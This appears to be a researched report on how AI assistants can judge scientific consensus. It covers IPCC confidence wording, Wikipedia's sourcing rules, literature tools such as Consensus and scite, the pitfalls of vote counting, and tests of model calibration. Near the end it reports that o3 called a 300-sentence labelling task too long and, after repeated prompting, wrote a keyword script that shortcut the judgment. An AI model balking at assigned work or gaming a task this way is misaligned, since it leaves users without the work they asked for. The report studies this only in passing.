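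*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people in the UK. In one, the researchers showed 802 people a forecast about 3°C of global warming, attributed it to the IPCC, and asked them to guess how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. The average guess was 42 when the forecast described this much warming as "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability", and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability".

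In another experiment, people took "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean similar chances, about 24 and 19 per cent. Yet 48 per cent thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 per cent for "a small possibility". People often say "unlikely" to contradict someone, which may be why it sounds like disagreement.

Part of the result may have another explanation. Someone who expects 3°C of warming may assume that most scientists expect it too, and so would reject the claim that it is unlikely. This fits the sixth experiment, in which the effect on perceived consensus weakened or disappeared when the forecast was for more warming than people expected.

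The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) overstates what the experiments found. The experiments measured how much people thought scientists agreed, how good they thought the evidence was and how worried they felt, but not whether they lost trust in science. In the experiment with 802 people, the wording also made no clear difference to how worried they felt.

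An assistant should give the percentages when it reports one of the IPCC's likelihood terms. In a study covering 24 countries, people tended to read these terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and printing the percentages next to the words helped. The assistant should use the official range, which for "unlikely" is 0 to 33 per cent, rather than the narrower 10 to 33 per cent used in the experiment.

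### How an AI should report a rating

The IPCC's summaries for policymakers are a good place to find a claim, but an assistant should usually quote the finding from the chapter. Governments have not negotiated the chapter's wording line by line, and it explains why the authors chose the rating. The summary gives the relevant chapter sections in curly brackets after each finding. The assistant should look the rating up rather than guess it from how the claim sounds, and give the year of the report. Then it should translate the rating:

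| Official wording | In plain words | What it doesn't mean |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of fact, such as "unequivocal" | The evidence is overwhelming | That nobody rated the evidence |
| High confidence | The authors think the finding is well supported | A 90 per cent chance |
| Low confidence | The evidence is weak or conflicting | Probably false |
| Very likely | At least a 90 per cent chance | Certain |
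| Unlikely | At most about a one in three chance | It won't happen |
| IARC Group 1 | It can cause cancer | It is as dangerous as everything else in the group |

Chapters can be wrong too. The IPCC's 2007 report predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* notes that this prediction proved inaccurate and helped prompt changes to the IPCC's procedures. The mistake was in a regional chapter but not in the summary for policymakers. The IPCC now has a formal process for correcting errors, so an assistant should check for corrections before quoting a striking number that appears in only one chapter.

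## Can Wikipedia's sourcing rules stand in for scientific consensus?

Most scientific questions have no IPCC report, and many have no systematic review, but a great many have a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued about how to present disputed claims since the encyclopedia was founded in 2001. Like an AI assistant, they have to describe what experts think without necessarily being experts themselves.

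Language models learn a lot from Wikipedia. It made up about 0.6 per cent of the text OpenAI collected for its 2020 model GPT-3, but about 3 per cent of what the model was trained on, because OpenAI sampled it more heavily than ordinary web pages. An assistant that searches the web will also come across it often, since English Wikipedia frequently appears at or near the top of Google's results (Sverrir Steinsson, *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, 2023).

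An assistant could trust Wikipedia's articles as summaries of expert opinion, or use Wikipedia's sourcing rules to rank the sources it finds. These are separate decisions, because volunteer editors can apply a good rule badly, and a rule that suits an encyclopedia may not suit a conversation.

### What the rules require

The central rule is the neutral point of view. Editors must give "due weight" to all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. It doesn't matter how many editors or members of the public hold a view. Wales suggested a rough test in 2003. If most experts hold a view, standard reference works should contain it. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. If hardly anyone holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia "regardless of whether it is true", except perhaps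 in an article of its own. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't mention people who think it is flat.

Under the same policy, editors should avoid false balance and state uncontested facts directly, for example by writing that the sky is blue rather than that some source believes it is.

A second guideline covers fringe theories, which depart significantly from the mainstream view in their field. Editors have to make clear that such a theory is fringe and explain how experts have responded to it. They can't rely only on its supporters' writing. The Civil Air Patrol, an auxiliary of the US Air Force, has adapted the guideline for its own wiki, CAPipedia, where *Fringe theories* tells writers to "simply restate what is said by independent secondary sources".

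The rules for medicine are stricter. Wikipedia's guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* requires all biomedical information, including in articles on alternative medicine, to come from secondary sources, which summarise other people's research. Its motto is "Cite reviews, don't write them." Wiki Education, which helps students edit Wikipedia, tells them in *poor medical sources* to avoid nearly all medical journal papers except reviews, even excellent studies by leading researchers.

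The most useful rule for an assistant is that an editor who writes that most scientists hold a view needs a reliable source that directly says so. Forty papers that agree with each other are not enough. Editors take the wording seriously enough that they argued on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard (2016) over whether to write "scientific consensus" or "scientific agreement" about genetically modified crops, though one of them dismissed the dispute as noise.

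Editors also use "consensus" for their own agreement about what an article should contain. According to Steinsson, this usually means that about two thirds of the participants in a discussion agree, provided they show knowledge of the rules. When a model reads "there is a clear consensus" on an article's discussion page, the phrase therefore describes agreement among editors, not scientists.

Finally, editors rate sources. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* summarises their past debates about newspapers, websites and other publications. Ratings run from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", which means editors should generally not cite the source for facts. Editors also blacklist some sites. The list is not a policy, and it covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly.

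Some ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list follow large votes, but others may reflect very few opinions. Two significant discussions are normally enough to list a source, and under the list's criteria a noticeboard discussion can count as significant with only two editors commenting. The labels can also mislead. The list's 2025 entry for the medical blog Science-Based Medicine has the label "no consensus", but the summary next to it describes the blog as generally reliable and not peer-reviewed.

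### How the rules shaped the article on homeopathy

Homeopaths treat patients with substances that they have diluted so heavily that often not one molecule of the original remains. In Wikipedia's early years, Steinsson recounts, the article used phrases such as "Advocates for homeopathy say" and "Critics of homeopathy say". By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". The current article follows the rules closely:

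| Rule | What editors wrote |
|---|---|
| State uncontested facts directly | The opening calls homeopathy pseudoscientific without attributing this to critics |
| Identify a fringe theory and give the experts' response | The introduction explains what homeopaths believe, then how it contradicts physics, chemistry and biology |
| Use reviews for medical claims | The article points to a series of meta-analyses |
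| Find a source for any statement about what experts think | The article lists national and international bodies that have judged homeopathy ineffective |

An assistant could safely use this article to tell a user that major scientific bodies have concluded that homeopathy doesn't work, but not that 99 per cent of doctors reject it, because those bodies didn't poll anyone.

The AI should also read what those bodies wrote. In 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council found no reliable evidence that homeopathy is effective for any health condition. On its own, that is weaker than a finding that homeopathy has no effect. The article's firmer wording also draws on basic chemistry, which gives no reason to expect an effect from a remedy with no active ingredient.

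### How the neutrality rule came to exclude fringe views

Steinsson traced the openings of 63 articles between 2001 and 2020, all on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He placed each version on a five-step scale:

1. The article treats the fringe view as normal and includes no criticism.
2. It presents an active dispute in which A says one thing and B another.
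3. It emphasises the critics' evidence but gives supporters space to rebut it.
4. It identifies the scientific consensus but still gives supporters some space.
5. It states the mainstream position as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe view.

Articles generally moved towards the fifth step, and none moved the other way. The core neutrality rule stayed in place throughout, but it was vague enough to support both "describe the controversy" and "say which side is right", and editors gradually switched from the first reading to the second.

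Steinsson thinks the switch happened because the editors who opposed it left. In 2005 and 2006 Wikipedia's elected arbitrators ruled on disputes about climate change and pseudoscience, and mainly sanctioned editors on the fringe side. Others on that side gave up after repeatedly losing arguments. Steinsson followed editors who had voted in contested referendums on fringe topics, and found that those on the fringe side had left at a higher rate. The editors who remained had more experience and more votes, so they won more often. In 2017 they voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for facts, and they deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years. Earlier attempts to ban such sources had failed.

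The tone of an article can therefore change while scientific opinion stays the same. A model that compared an early version of the homeopathy article with the 2020 version might conclude that doctors had turned against homeopathy, when the main change was in how editors interpreted their own rule.

It also means that agreement among the editors is poor evidence by itself. Tucker and Miller both want a consensus to survive among people with different biases, but many of the dissenting editors had quit or been banned. The case against homeopathy doesn't depend on the editors' agreement, though, because anyone can read the Australian council's findings. Steinsson's results are harder to interpret for political subjects, because he puts support for conservatism in the same camp as support for pseudoscience. A shift away from that camp could be a gain in accuracy, a political slant or some of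 each.

### Accuracy and slant

In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked academic reviewers to compare 42 science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. They found about four errors or omissions per article in Wikipedia and about three in *Britannica*. The comparison is more than twenty years old and predates Wikipedia's fringe and medical guidelines, though people still cite it as proof that Wikipedia is nearly as good. It also counted errors, and an article could get every date and formula right but still misstate the level of scientific agreement by presenting a speculative theory as settled.

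*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that earlier research found Wikipedia neutral overall but less so in political articles, where the direction of the bias has changed over time. One suggested cause is that editors are disproportionately Western, young, white and male. Large studies of editing have also found that articles tend to be moderate when their editors are politically divided, and are more likely to reflect the editors' views when the editors are few or like-minded. Every article's editing history is public, so an assistant can check how many people have worked on a page before relying on it.

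### Sanger's objection to the source ratings

Larry Sanger wrote Wikipedia's original neutrality rule and now condemns the way editors apply it. He meant the rule to make articles cover a broad range of perspectives without taking sides. He has called for Wikipedia to abolish its "source blacklists", which he regards as biased against conservative and other dissenting outlets.

This complaint has a real basis. The neutrality rule counts a view as significant if reliable sources publish it, and editors decide which sources are reliable. If they reject the outlets that hold a view, it no longer counts as significant. Steinsson gives the example of a claim that the *New York Times* calls a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* does not. Editors rate the *Times* as reliable and the *Post* as unreliable, so the article can state as fact that the claim is a conspiracy theory. Under the older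 reading of the rule, the article would have given both newspapers' positions.

Wikipedia's defenders can reply that the rules allow biased sources, and that editors are supposed to deprecate a source for fabrication or serious errors, not for its opinions. Steinsson's history gives Sanger some support, since the bans came after many of their likely opponents had left. But that doesn't show that the bans were wrong, because a newspaper can be unreliable even if its likely defenders didn't vote.

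The objection matters much less for most scientific claims, because the rules direct editors to reviews and academic work, rather than the *Times* or the *Post*, on questions such as whether homeopathy works. It matters more when an article on a politically charged question relies heavily on news reports, as one about the origin of COVID-19 might. An assistant can avoid most of the problem by going straight to the research and ignoring the newspaper ratings.

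### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased. Two studies compared the sources that the encyclopedias cite. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted nearly 600,000 citations by the kind of institution behind them, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) used Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources.

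| Share of citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.6% | about 10% |
| Rated "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Rated "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Sanger could fairly object that the last three rows judge Grokipedia by its rival's standards. But *What did Elon change?* also used ratings from outside Wikipedia and still found more low-quality sources in Grokipedia. The academic share doesn't depend on anyone's ratings and is the most relevant figure for scientific questions. Grokipedia also cites proportionally more government, corporate and advocacy sources. Government sources can include national health agencies, so that part of the difference isn't necessarily a weakness.

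These percentages don't show whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. They may also be out of date. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compared 1,394 pairs of articles, notes that all the earlier studies used Grokipedia version 0.1, whose articles were much longer than those in version 0.2.

The table also shows that about 84 per cent of Wikipedia's own citations fall outside the three rated groups. An assistant that ranked sources by the list alone would have no guidance for most of what it found.

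### Smaller languages and circular sources

About one in four Wikipedia editors work mainly in English, and the rest work across some 300 other languages. The core rules are the same, but a small group can control how a smaller edition applies them. Steinsson cites the Croatian Wikipedia, which lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-LGBT rhetoric. His source dates from 2013, so the articles may have improved since, but the case shows that editors don't always follow the rules. If someone asks a scientific question in Croatian, an assistant should not assume that the Croatian article has had as much scrutiny as the English one.

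An error on Wikipedia can also end up supporting itself, when a journalist copies an unsourced claim and an editor then cites the newspaper article as proof. Wikipedia warns editors about this and doesn't let them cite Wikipedia itself. Language models make such loops easier to create. A model could learn an error from Wikipedia and repeat it on a website, an editor could cite the website, and the next model could train on both. The claim would then seem to have several sources when it has only one. Models also cite papers that don't exist, and a hurried editor may not check them.

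An assistant can often detect circular sourcing by opening the cited source and comparing its publication date with the date the sentence was added to Wikipedia. If the sentence was in Wikipedia first, the source may have copied it.

### Which rules an assistant should copy

An AI assistant can adopt Wikipedia's consensus rule almost unchanged. If it finds forty supportive papers, it can report that number, but it needs a survey, an assessment or a similar source before it says that most scientists agree. Due weight is also a good default for deciding how much space to give each side.

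The medical rule needs more care, because it ranks documents by type, not by whether their data are sound. The Egyptian ivermectin trial was a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, so Wikipedia's editors could not have cited it for a medical claim, but they could have cited a published meta-analysis that included it. Wikipedia tells its volunteers not to do their own analysis, partly because readers can't tell whether an anonymous editor is competent. An assistant that can show its calculations has less reason to avoid such analysis, and it would have learned more from recalculating the pooled result without the suspect trial than from knowing that the paper was a review.

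Blanket judgments about publishers are also risky. Wiki Education lists MDPI and Frontiers as examples of predatory publishers, meaning ones that take authors' money and do little real checking. Both publish huge numbers of papers of very uneven quality. A student who avoids them can usually cite something else, but an assistant that filtered them out could miss the only trial of a treatment.

The rule about tiny minorities suits an encyclopedia better than a conversation. Wikipedia's article on the Earth can ignore flat-Earth believers, but a user who asks whether they might be right needs an answer.

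### Questions that are too new or too obscure

The rules work worst where nobody has written a good secondary source. When a new paper claims a discovery, editors are supposed to wait for later studies or reviews, and they are not supposed to create an article on a subject that has no reliable sources. That is sensible for an encyclopedia, but it leaves an assistant without a summary to draw on when a user asks about that day's news. For example, the first secondary sources on the announcement of possible life on K2-18b were news stories, so weighing views by their prominence would have favoured a claim that few astrobiologists accepted.

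A treatment for a rare disease may have two small trials and no review for decades. Under the medical rule, an editor could write almost nothing about it. An assistant can tell the user that it found no review and describe the two trials as early evidence.

The rules also put new ideas at a disadvantage, including correct ones. If Wikipedia had existed in 1984, its editors would have had to present the bacterial theory of ulcers as a minority view at best. The article would have accurately described what doctors believed, but it would have given patients the wrong explanation for their ulcers.

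## How do AI literature tools estimate support for a claim, and how accurate are they?

If nobody has surveyed the experts or reviewed the evidence on a question, an assistant can still go to the research papers. Several AI tools search them and estimate how far they support a claim. The process usually has four steps:

1. The tool turns the user's question into one or more searches.
2. It retrieves papers and ranks them.
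3. A language model reads each paper, or only its abstract, and labels it as supporting the claim, opposing it or giving a mixed result.
4. The tool adds up the labels, or a language model writes a summary.

Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, does all four. According to UBC Wiki, it matches papers to the question's meaning as well as its keywords, then ranks them by citations, recency and journal. Tay (2025) writes in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that the type of study also affects the ranking. If the user asks a yes/no question, such as "Does caffeine improve memory?" (an example from Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1*, 2026), the results include a coloured bar called the Consensus Meter. It shows the percentage of papers that answer yes, possibly, mixed or no.

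Other tools skip or change some of the steps. The tool scite labels citations instead of papers, classifying each citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the earlier work. It therefore describes how researchers received a paper rather than answering a user's question. Elicit fills in a table with a row for each paper and columns such as the number of participants and the main result. Two research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, answer in prose. OpenScholar retrieves papers, drafts an answer and revises it using a language model's feedback. PaperQA2 summarises passages, scores them for relevance and answers from the highest-scoring ones.

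### McGill's test of Consensus

Consensus searches for papers before its language model writes anything, and its makers promise that every paper it cites is real. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes a writer's attempts to make Consensus fail in September 2025. The writer mostly used the free Quick mode, which reads the abstracts of up to ten papers. They found no invented references, although they checked only some of the hundreds that Consensus produced. A search for a made-up disease, "venous vitreous adenoma", found no relevant papers.

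The meter did worse. For "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the written summary correctly reported that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but the meter pointed mostly to yes. A mouse study can count as a yes, even though the person asking presumably wants to know about people. The writer saw similarly misleading results for craniosacral therapy for chronic pain, essential oils' effect on memory, and whether skin quickly absorbs fentanyl.

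The wording of the question also affected the answer. A search for the "benefits" of cupping, in which a practitioner applies suction cups to the skin, gave a favourable answer. A search for the "scientific consensus" on cupping turned up different papers, and the answer was that there was too little good evidence. An assistant using such a tool should therefore reword leading questions neutrally before searching.

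Even identical questions got different answers. The McGill writer asked three times how safe it is to take acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, during pregnancy. Only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might explain the link with developmental problems in children. Amy Bergeron, a librarian at the Université de Montréal, asked about two surgical techniques, and Quick mode and the paid Pro mode gave opposite answers about which has more complications. When the McGill writer repeated her question, the two modes' answers agreed.

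The writer also asked eight AI tools, including Elicit, four questions. The tools did well overall, and Elicit was one of those that pointed out the problem with the acetaminophen studies. Four questions are too few to rank the tools, which have probably all changed since. Newer models may make the summaries more consistent, but they won't fix the meter if it still weights weak and strong studies equally.

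### How reliable are the labels?

Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations from systematic reviews that had cited retracted papers.

| Label | scite | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

The reported accuracy scores imply that scite's label matched the researchers' label for 41 of the 98 citations. In nearly all the errors, scite labelled a citation that expressed an opinion as a neutral mention. An assistant therefore shouldn't conclude that nobody has contradicted a paper just because scite shows no contrasting citations for it. However, the sample is small and unusual, and the test is more than three years old.

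Recent language models can do much better at this task. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) used one to label how 127 papers on a computer vision problem discuss each other. The model read every paragraph in which one paper discussed another, rather than a single sentence. A person checked the labels for 150 pairs of papers, and the model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and false labels. Papers in this field often compare their results directly with those of named rivals, which may make opinions of other work easier to identify than in, say, a medical paper.

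Hedged passages are harder to classify. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) had three LLMs rate 6,858 passages on whether they presented certain mathematical models as descriptions of how the mind works or merely as useful tools. The LLMs' scores agreed well on passages in the two most common categories (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on those in the middle of the scale (0.14). The scale had seven categories, and only 1.4 per cent of the articles stayed in one category throughout. A tool that gives each paper a single label would hide most of that variation. Deciding whether a drug trial found a benefit is usually easier, but discussion sections can be just as hedged.

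Two tools for biologists check papers against a hypothesis that the user supplies. Kim, Kwon and Lee, in *Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening* (2026), have a model read each paper separately and decide whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis. They report high accuracy on a standard labelling test, and slightly higher precision when they combine several models. Their tool also performed well on several well-established hypotheses, but those are easy cases because most of the papers agree. *SKiM-GPT* scores each hypothesis, and its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists (0.84 out of 1), though the test had only 14 hypotheses. Neither result shows how well such tools would do on questions that scientists in a field disagree about.

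### Why counting studies goes wrong

A tool that labels every study correctly can still get the wrong answer by adding up the labels. Statisticians use the term "vote counting" for judging a claim by how many studies report positive or negative results, without weighing the studies.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2.9 mmHg, and 20 trials test it, each with a standard error of 2. A trial will report a statistically significant benefit only if it finds a reduction of at least 3.9 mmHg (1.96 × 2). The true effect is smaller than that, so each trial has about a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. On average, 6 trials will report a benefit and 14 will report no significant difference. If a tool labels those 14 as "no", its meter will show 30 per cent yes and 70 per cent no, even though the drug works.

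More trials make this worse. The chance that fewer than half will report a benefit is 95 per cent with 20 such trials and more than 99.9 per cent with 100.

Pooling the 20 results, as a meta-analysis does, reduces the standard error from 2 to 2/√20, or 0.45, which is small enough to detect the effect almost every time. The same trials can therefore give very different impressions:

| Way of summarising the 20 trials | Typical result |
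|---|---|
| Share that found a significant benefit | 30% |
| Share that found any reduction, however small | 93% |
| Pooled estimate | 2.9 mmHg (95% interval 2.0 to 3.8) |
| Average of the significant trials only | 5.2 mmHg |

The 14 trials that the meter counts against the drug would find an average reduction of about 1.9 mmHg, so together they are evidence that the drug works. The 6 significant trials would exaggerate its effect, because only an unusually large reduction could reach statistical significance.

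A "no" would be much stronger evidence if the trials were larger. If each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, 14 null results out of 20 would be almost impossible unless the effect was smaller than expected or absent. Readers therefore can't properly interpret a meter that leaves out the size of the studies.

Selective publication would distort the meter in the other direction. If journals published only the 6 significant trials, the meter would show 100 per cent yes, and pooling those trials would give an estimate of 5.2 mmHg, nearly double the true effect.

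### Can models match a systematic review?

Language models can make the same mistake with real trials. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders. None found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. When systematic reviewers pooled the trials, survival to hospital discharge was 21 per cent higher with continuous compressions (95 per cent interval, 1 to 46 per cent). A model given all three trials answered that there was no difference.

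MedEvidence is a test with 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Polzak and colleagues gave 25 models the studies behind each conclusion, so the models didn't have to find them. For about two thirds of the studies, only the abstract was available. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there weren't enough data.

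The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4 per cent of the time. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each question averaged 72 per cent, but they answered only 20 questions each.

DeepSeek V3 got 92 per cent of the questions right when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer. When none of them did, which is when a reader most needs a synthesis, it got 41 per cent. The models did worst on effects that the reviewers had called uncertain. In one case, a model concluded from two studies that starting HIV treatment early raised the risk of a complication. The reviewers were unsure, because few patients had the complication, diagnosing it is subjective, and in one of the studies the people making the diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received. Instructing the models to grade the quality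 of each study didn't solve the problem, and models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were based on.

The answer key also has an error close to the one in the CPR example, because it records "no difference" where reviewers had written "no significant difference". The 25 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. Those 25 answered from a prompt, whereas a current AI agent can extract the numbers and pool them in code. MedEvidence is good evidence that summarising a set of abstracts is a poor substitute for a meta-analysis, but it doesn't show how well a current agent would do if it carried out the analysis properly.

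### Checking claims against the wider literature

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (October 2026) includes the search for studies, which MedEvidence leaves out. It uses 718 short claims from five databases that experts maintain in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as the claim that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. The curators' records provide the correct answer, "support" or "refute". For planets, "refute" means that astronomers announced the planet and later found that it wasn't there.

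In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 claims from two of the molecular biology databases. Its answers matched the databases 60.3 per cent of the time when it read one abstract that an expert had chosen as a reference, and 52.2 per cent of the time when it read five abstracts from an automatic search. These results are poor, because always answering "support" would have scored 55 per cent. The model also scored about 55 per cent with no documents. It answered "refute" too often, apparently because it treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as evidence against the claim.

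The researchers then built a system called ProClaim, which keeps searching until it has enough evidence. In each round it retrieves papers, extracts the relevant facts and saves each one with its source and a label of support, refute or neutral. A small separate program scores whether the evidence is sufficient, and the search stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The researchers compared ProClaim with other systems, including adapted versions of PaperQA2 and OpenScholar and two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex. All of them used the same paper search, and any of them could answer "uncertain". Combining the five databases in proportion to their size gives these approximate results:

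| System | Agreed with the database | Answered "uncertain" | Correct when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProClaim | 73% | 12% | 83% |
| Claude Code | 68% | 17% | 82% |
| Codex | 68% | 15% | 79% |
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 14% | 76% |
| OpenScholar | 31% | 60% | 76% |

OpenScholar scored low mostly because it often answered "uncertain". When it did give a verdict, it was right about as often as PaperQA2. A user might reasonably prefer "uncertain" to a wrong answer, but a tool that gives no verdict on 60 per cent of established claims isn't much help. The researchers had to rephrase the claims as questions for OpenScholar, which may have hurt its performance.

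The form in which the model reads the papers also matters. On a sample of 200 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 65 per cent of the time when given the abstracts of the retrieved papers, 70 per cent when given the full texts where available, and 77 per cent when given ProClaim's list of labelled facts from the same papers. An assistant will probably do better if it notes what each paper found before reaching a verdict than if it reads them all at once.

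The test doesn't measure what most researchers believe. In one database, a claim counts as supported if at least five papers agree on it, which is a form of vote counting. In another, two supporting papers can be enough if the curators have accepted the claim. Every claim also has a definite answer, so the test can't show whether a system recognises an open question.

### Weighting papers by citations

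A tool could give influential papers more weight. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for a superconductor. Physicists have argued since the 1980s about how these materials work.

The researchers took 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, almost 18,000 papers. A language model scored how strongly each one supported each of nine possible mechanisms, from 0 to 5. Only 5,446 papers supported any of them. The researchers excluded the other 70 per cent or so, much as Cook's count of climate papers excluded most abstracts. In the papers that remained, support was split between several mechanisms and varied with the type of material, which fits what physicists say about their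 own disagreement.

They then multiplied each paper's scores by its number of citations and by a factor that favours newer research techniques:

weight = citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of each technique in years)

Under this formula, a paper that uses a 60-year-old technique needs about 12 times as many citations to count as much as one that uses a 10-year-old technique. For cuprates, the best-known family of high-temperature superconductors, the weighting increased apparent support for a mechanism involving waves in the density of electric charge. Because citations and the technique's age were factored in at the same time, the result doesn't show how much of the shift came from citations alone.

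It is a warning sign that, for superconducting elements such as lead and mercury, the weighting moved support away from the textbook explanation that vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weighting can bring out new interpretations. A simpler explanation is that physicists settled the question decades ago, using techniques that the formula now discounts. Weighting by recency can make a settled question look open, because researchers rarely write new papers to defend what everyone accepts.

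The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a citation supports or criticises a paper, so a paper widely known to be wrong could gain weight from citations that criticise it. When they checked 50 papers with different prompts and models, the scores stayed broadly similar, varying most between models. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one prompt, but nobody knows the correct mechanism scores, so similar scores could share the same error.

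### Reading the percentage on a meter

SMU Libraries show a meter for the question of whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter counted 7 of the 17 studies as yes, 2 as possibly, 4 as mixed and 4 as no, so its bar showed 41 per cent yes. Adding the "possibly" studies raises the figure to 53 per cent, and counting only the clear answers raises it to 64 per cent (7 of 11). The choice of what to count can matter even more with other questions. In an example from Bentley University's *what is consensus ai*, on whether adding L-theanine to coffee improves focus, half of the papers were counted as yes and another 36 per cent as possibly.

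Like the counts of climate papers, the meter describes papers rather than people, so none of the chess figures is the share of education researchers who think chess helps. The 41 per cent figure isn't the probability that chess helps either, and the meter doesn't show how much children improve.

Seventeen studies are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample from a large literature, the true share of yeses could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent. The search engine instead chose them by relevance, citations and other signals, so the real uncertainty is larger.

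The tools are much more useful for finding papers. Within seconds, they can find relevant studies that a user wouldn't have known to search for, and a divided bar is a quick sign that the published results conflict. Bergeron advises people to use them to find references and then read the papers, without relying too heavily on the summaries. Consensus helps by showing how many of the studies behind each answer are randomised trials. An assistant answering the chess question could start with the randomised trials, since children who choose to play chess may already be doing well at school. It could then check whether the four studies that found no benefit were large enough to detect one.

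## How well do language models judge how settled a claim is?

A language model often estimates how sure scientists are without looking anything up. Researchers can test these estimates using claims that experts have already rated. They take a sentence from an IPCC report, delete the confidence label at the end and ask a model to restore it.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, ran this test with ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. Each sentence originally ended with a rating of low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to choose one of those four ratings for each of 300 test sentences, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

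| Who restored the labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| A small model trained on the other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| Three people with no climate expertise | 36.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search, corrected for lucky guesses, is (0.487 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.32, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 300 sentences, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, so the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance.

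Nobody should expect a score of 100 per cent, because the IPCC's guidance leaves its authors some freedom in choosing a level. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even climate scientists might not do well on this test, though they didn't test any.

### How much comes from the wording

When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, it responded that the task was too long. After repeated prompting, it wrote a short program that labelled sentences by looking for certain words, such as "very likely" for high confidence, "suggest" for medium and "unlikely" for low. The program labelled 40.7 per cent of the sentences correctly.

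That is more than the three people scored, and about two thirds of the way from random guessing to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. It required no knowledge of the climate. IPCC writers choose their words with the evidence in mind, so a sentence's tone partly indicates the answer. A question like "Will Cape Town get drier?" has no such clues, and a model may do worse on it than on the IPCC's sentence about the same thing.

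Nearly all the models rated the claims higher on average than the IPCC had, and they particularly overrated claims with low or medium confidence. Part of the error on those claims is unavoidable, because "low" is the bottom of the scale and any mistake about a "low" claim has to be too high. The average across all claims is better evidence of a tendency to overrate. On a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.07 too high on average, while Meta's Llama 3 70B was 0.44 too high.

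### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often set how much they write. Lacombe and colleagues varied this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter version of Gemini, from no reasoning to 24,576 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The model restored 41.7 per cent of the labels with no reasoning, 45.0 per cent with a little, 35.7 per cent with 768 tokens, and 41.7 per cent with the maximum.

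They also asked the model to sort substances and exposures from the cancer agency IARC's list of 1,053 into IARC's groups. Accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 per cent as soon as the model started to reason. The model also became more overconfident on both tests. Its average rating rose from 6 to 21 per cent above the experts' average on the IPCC sentences, and from 16 to 36 per cent above on the IARC list.

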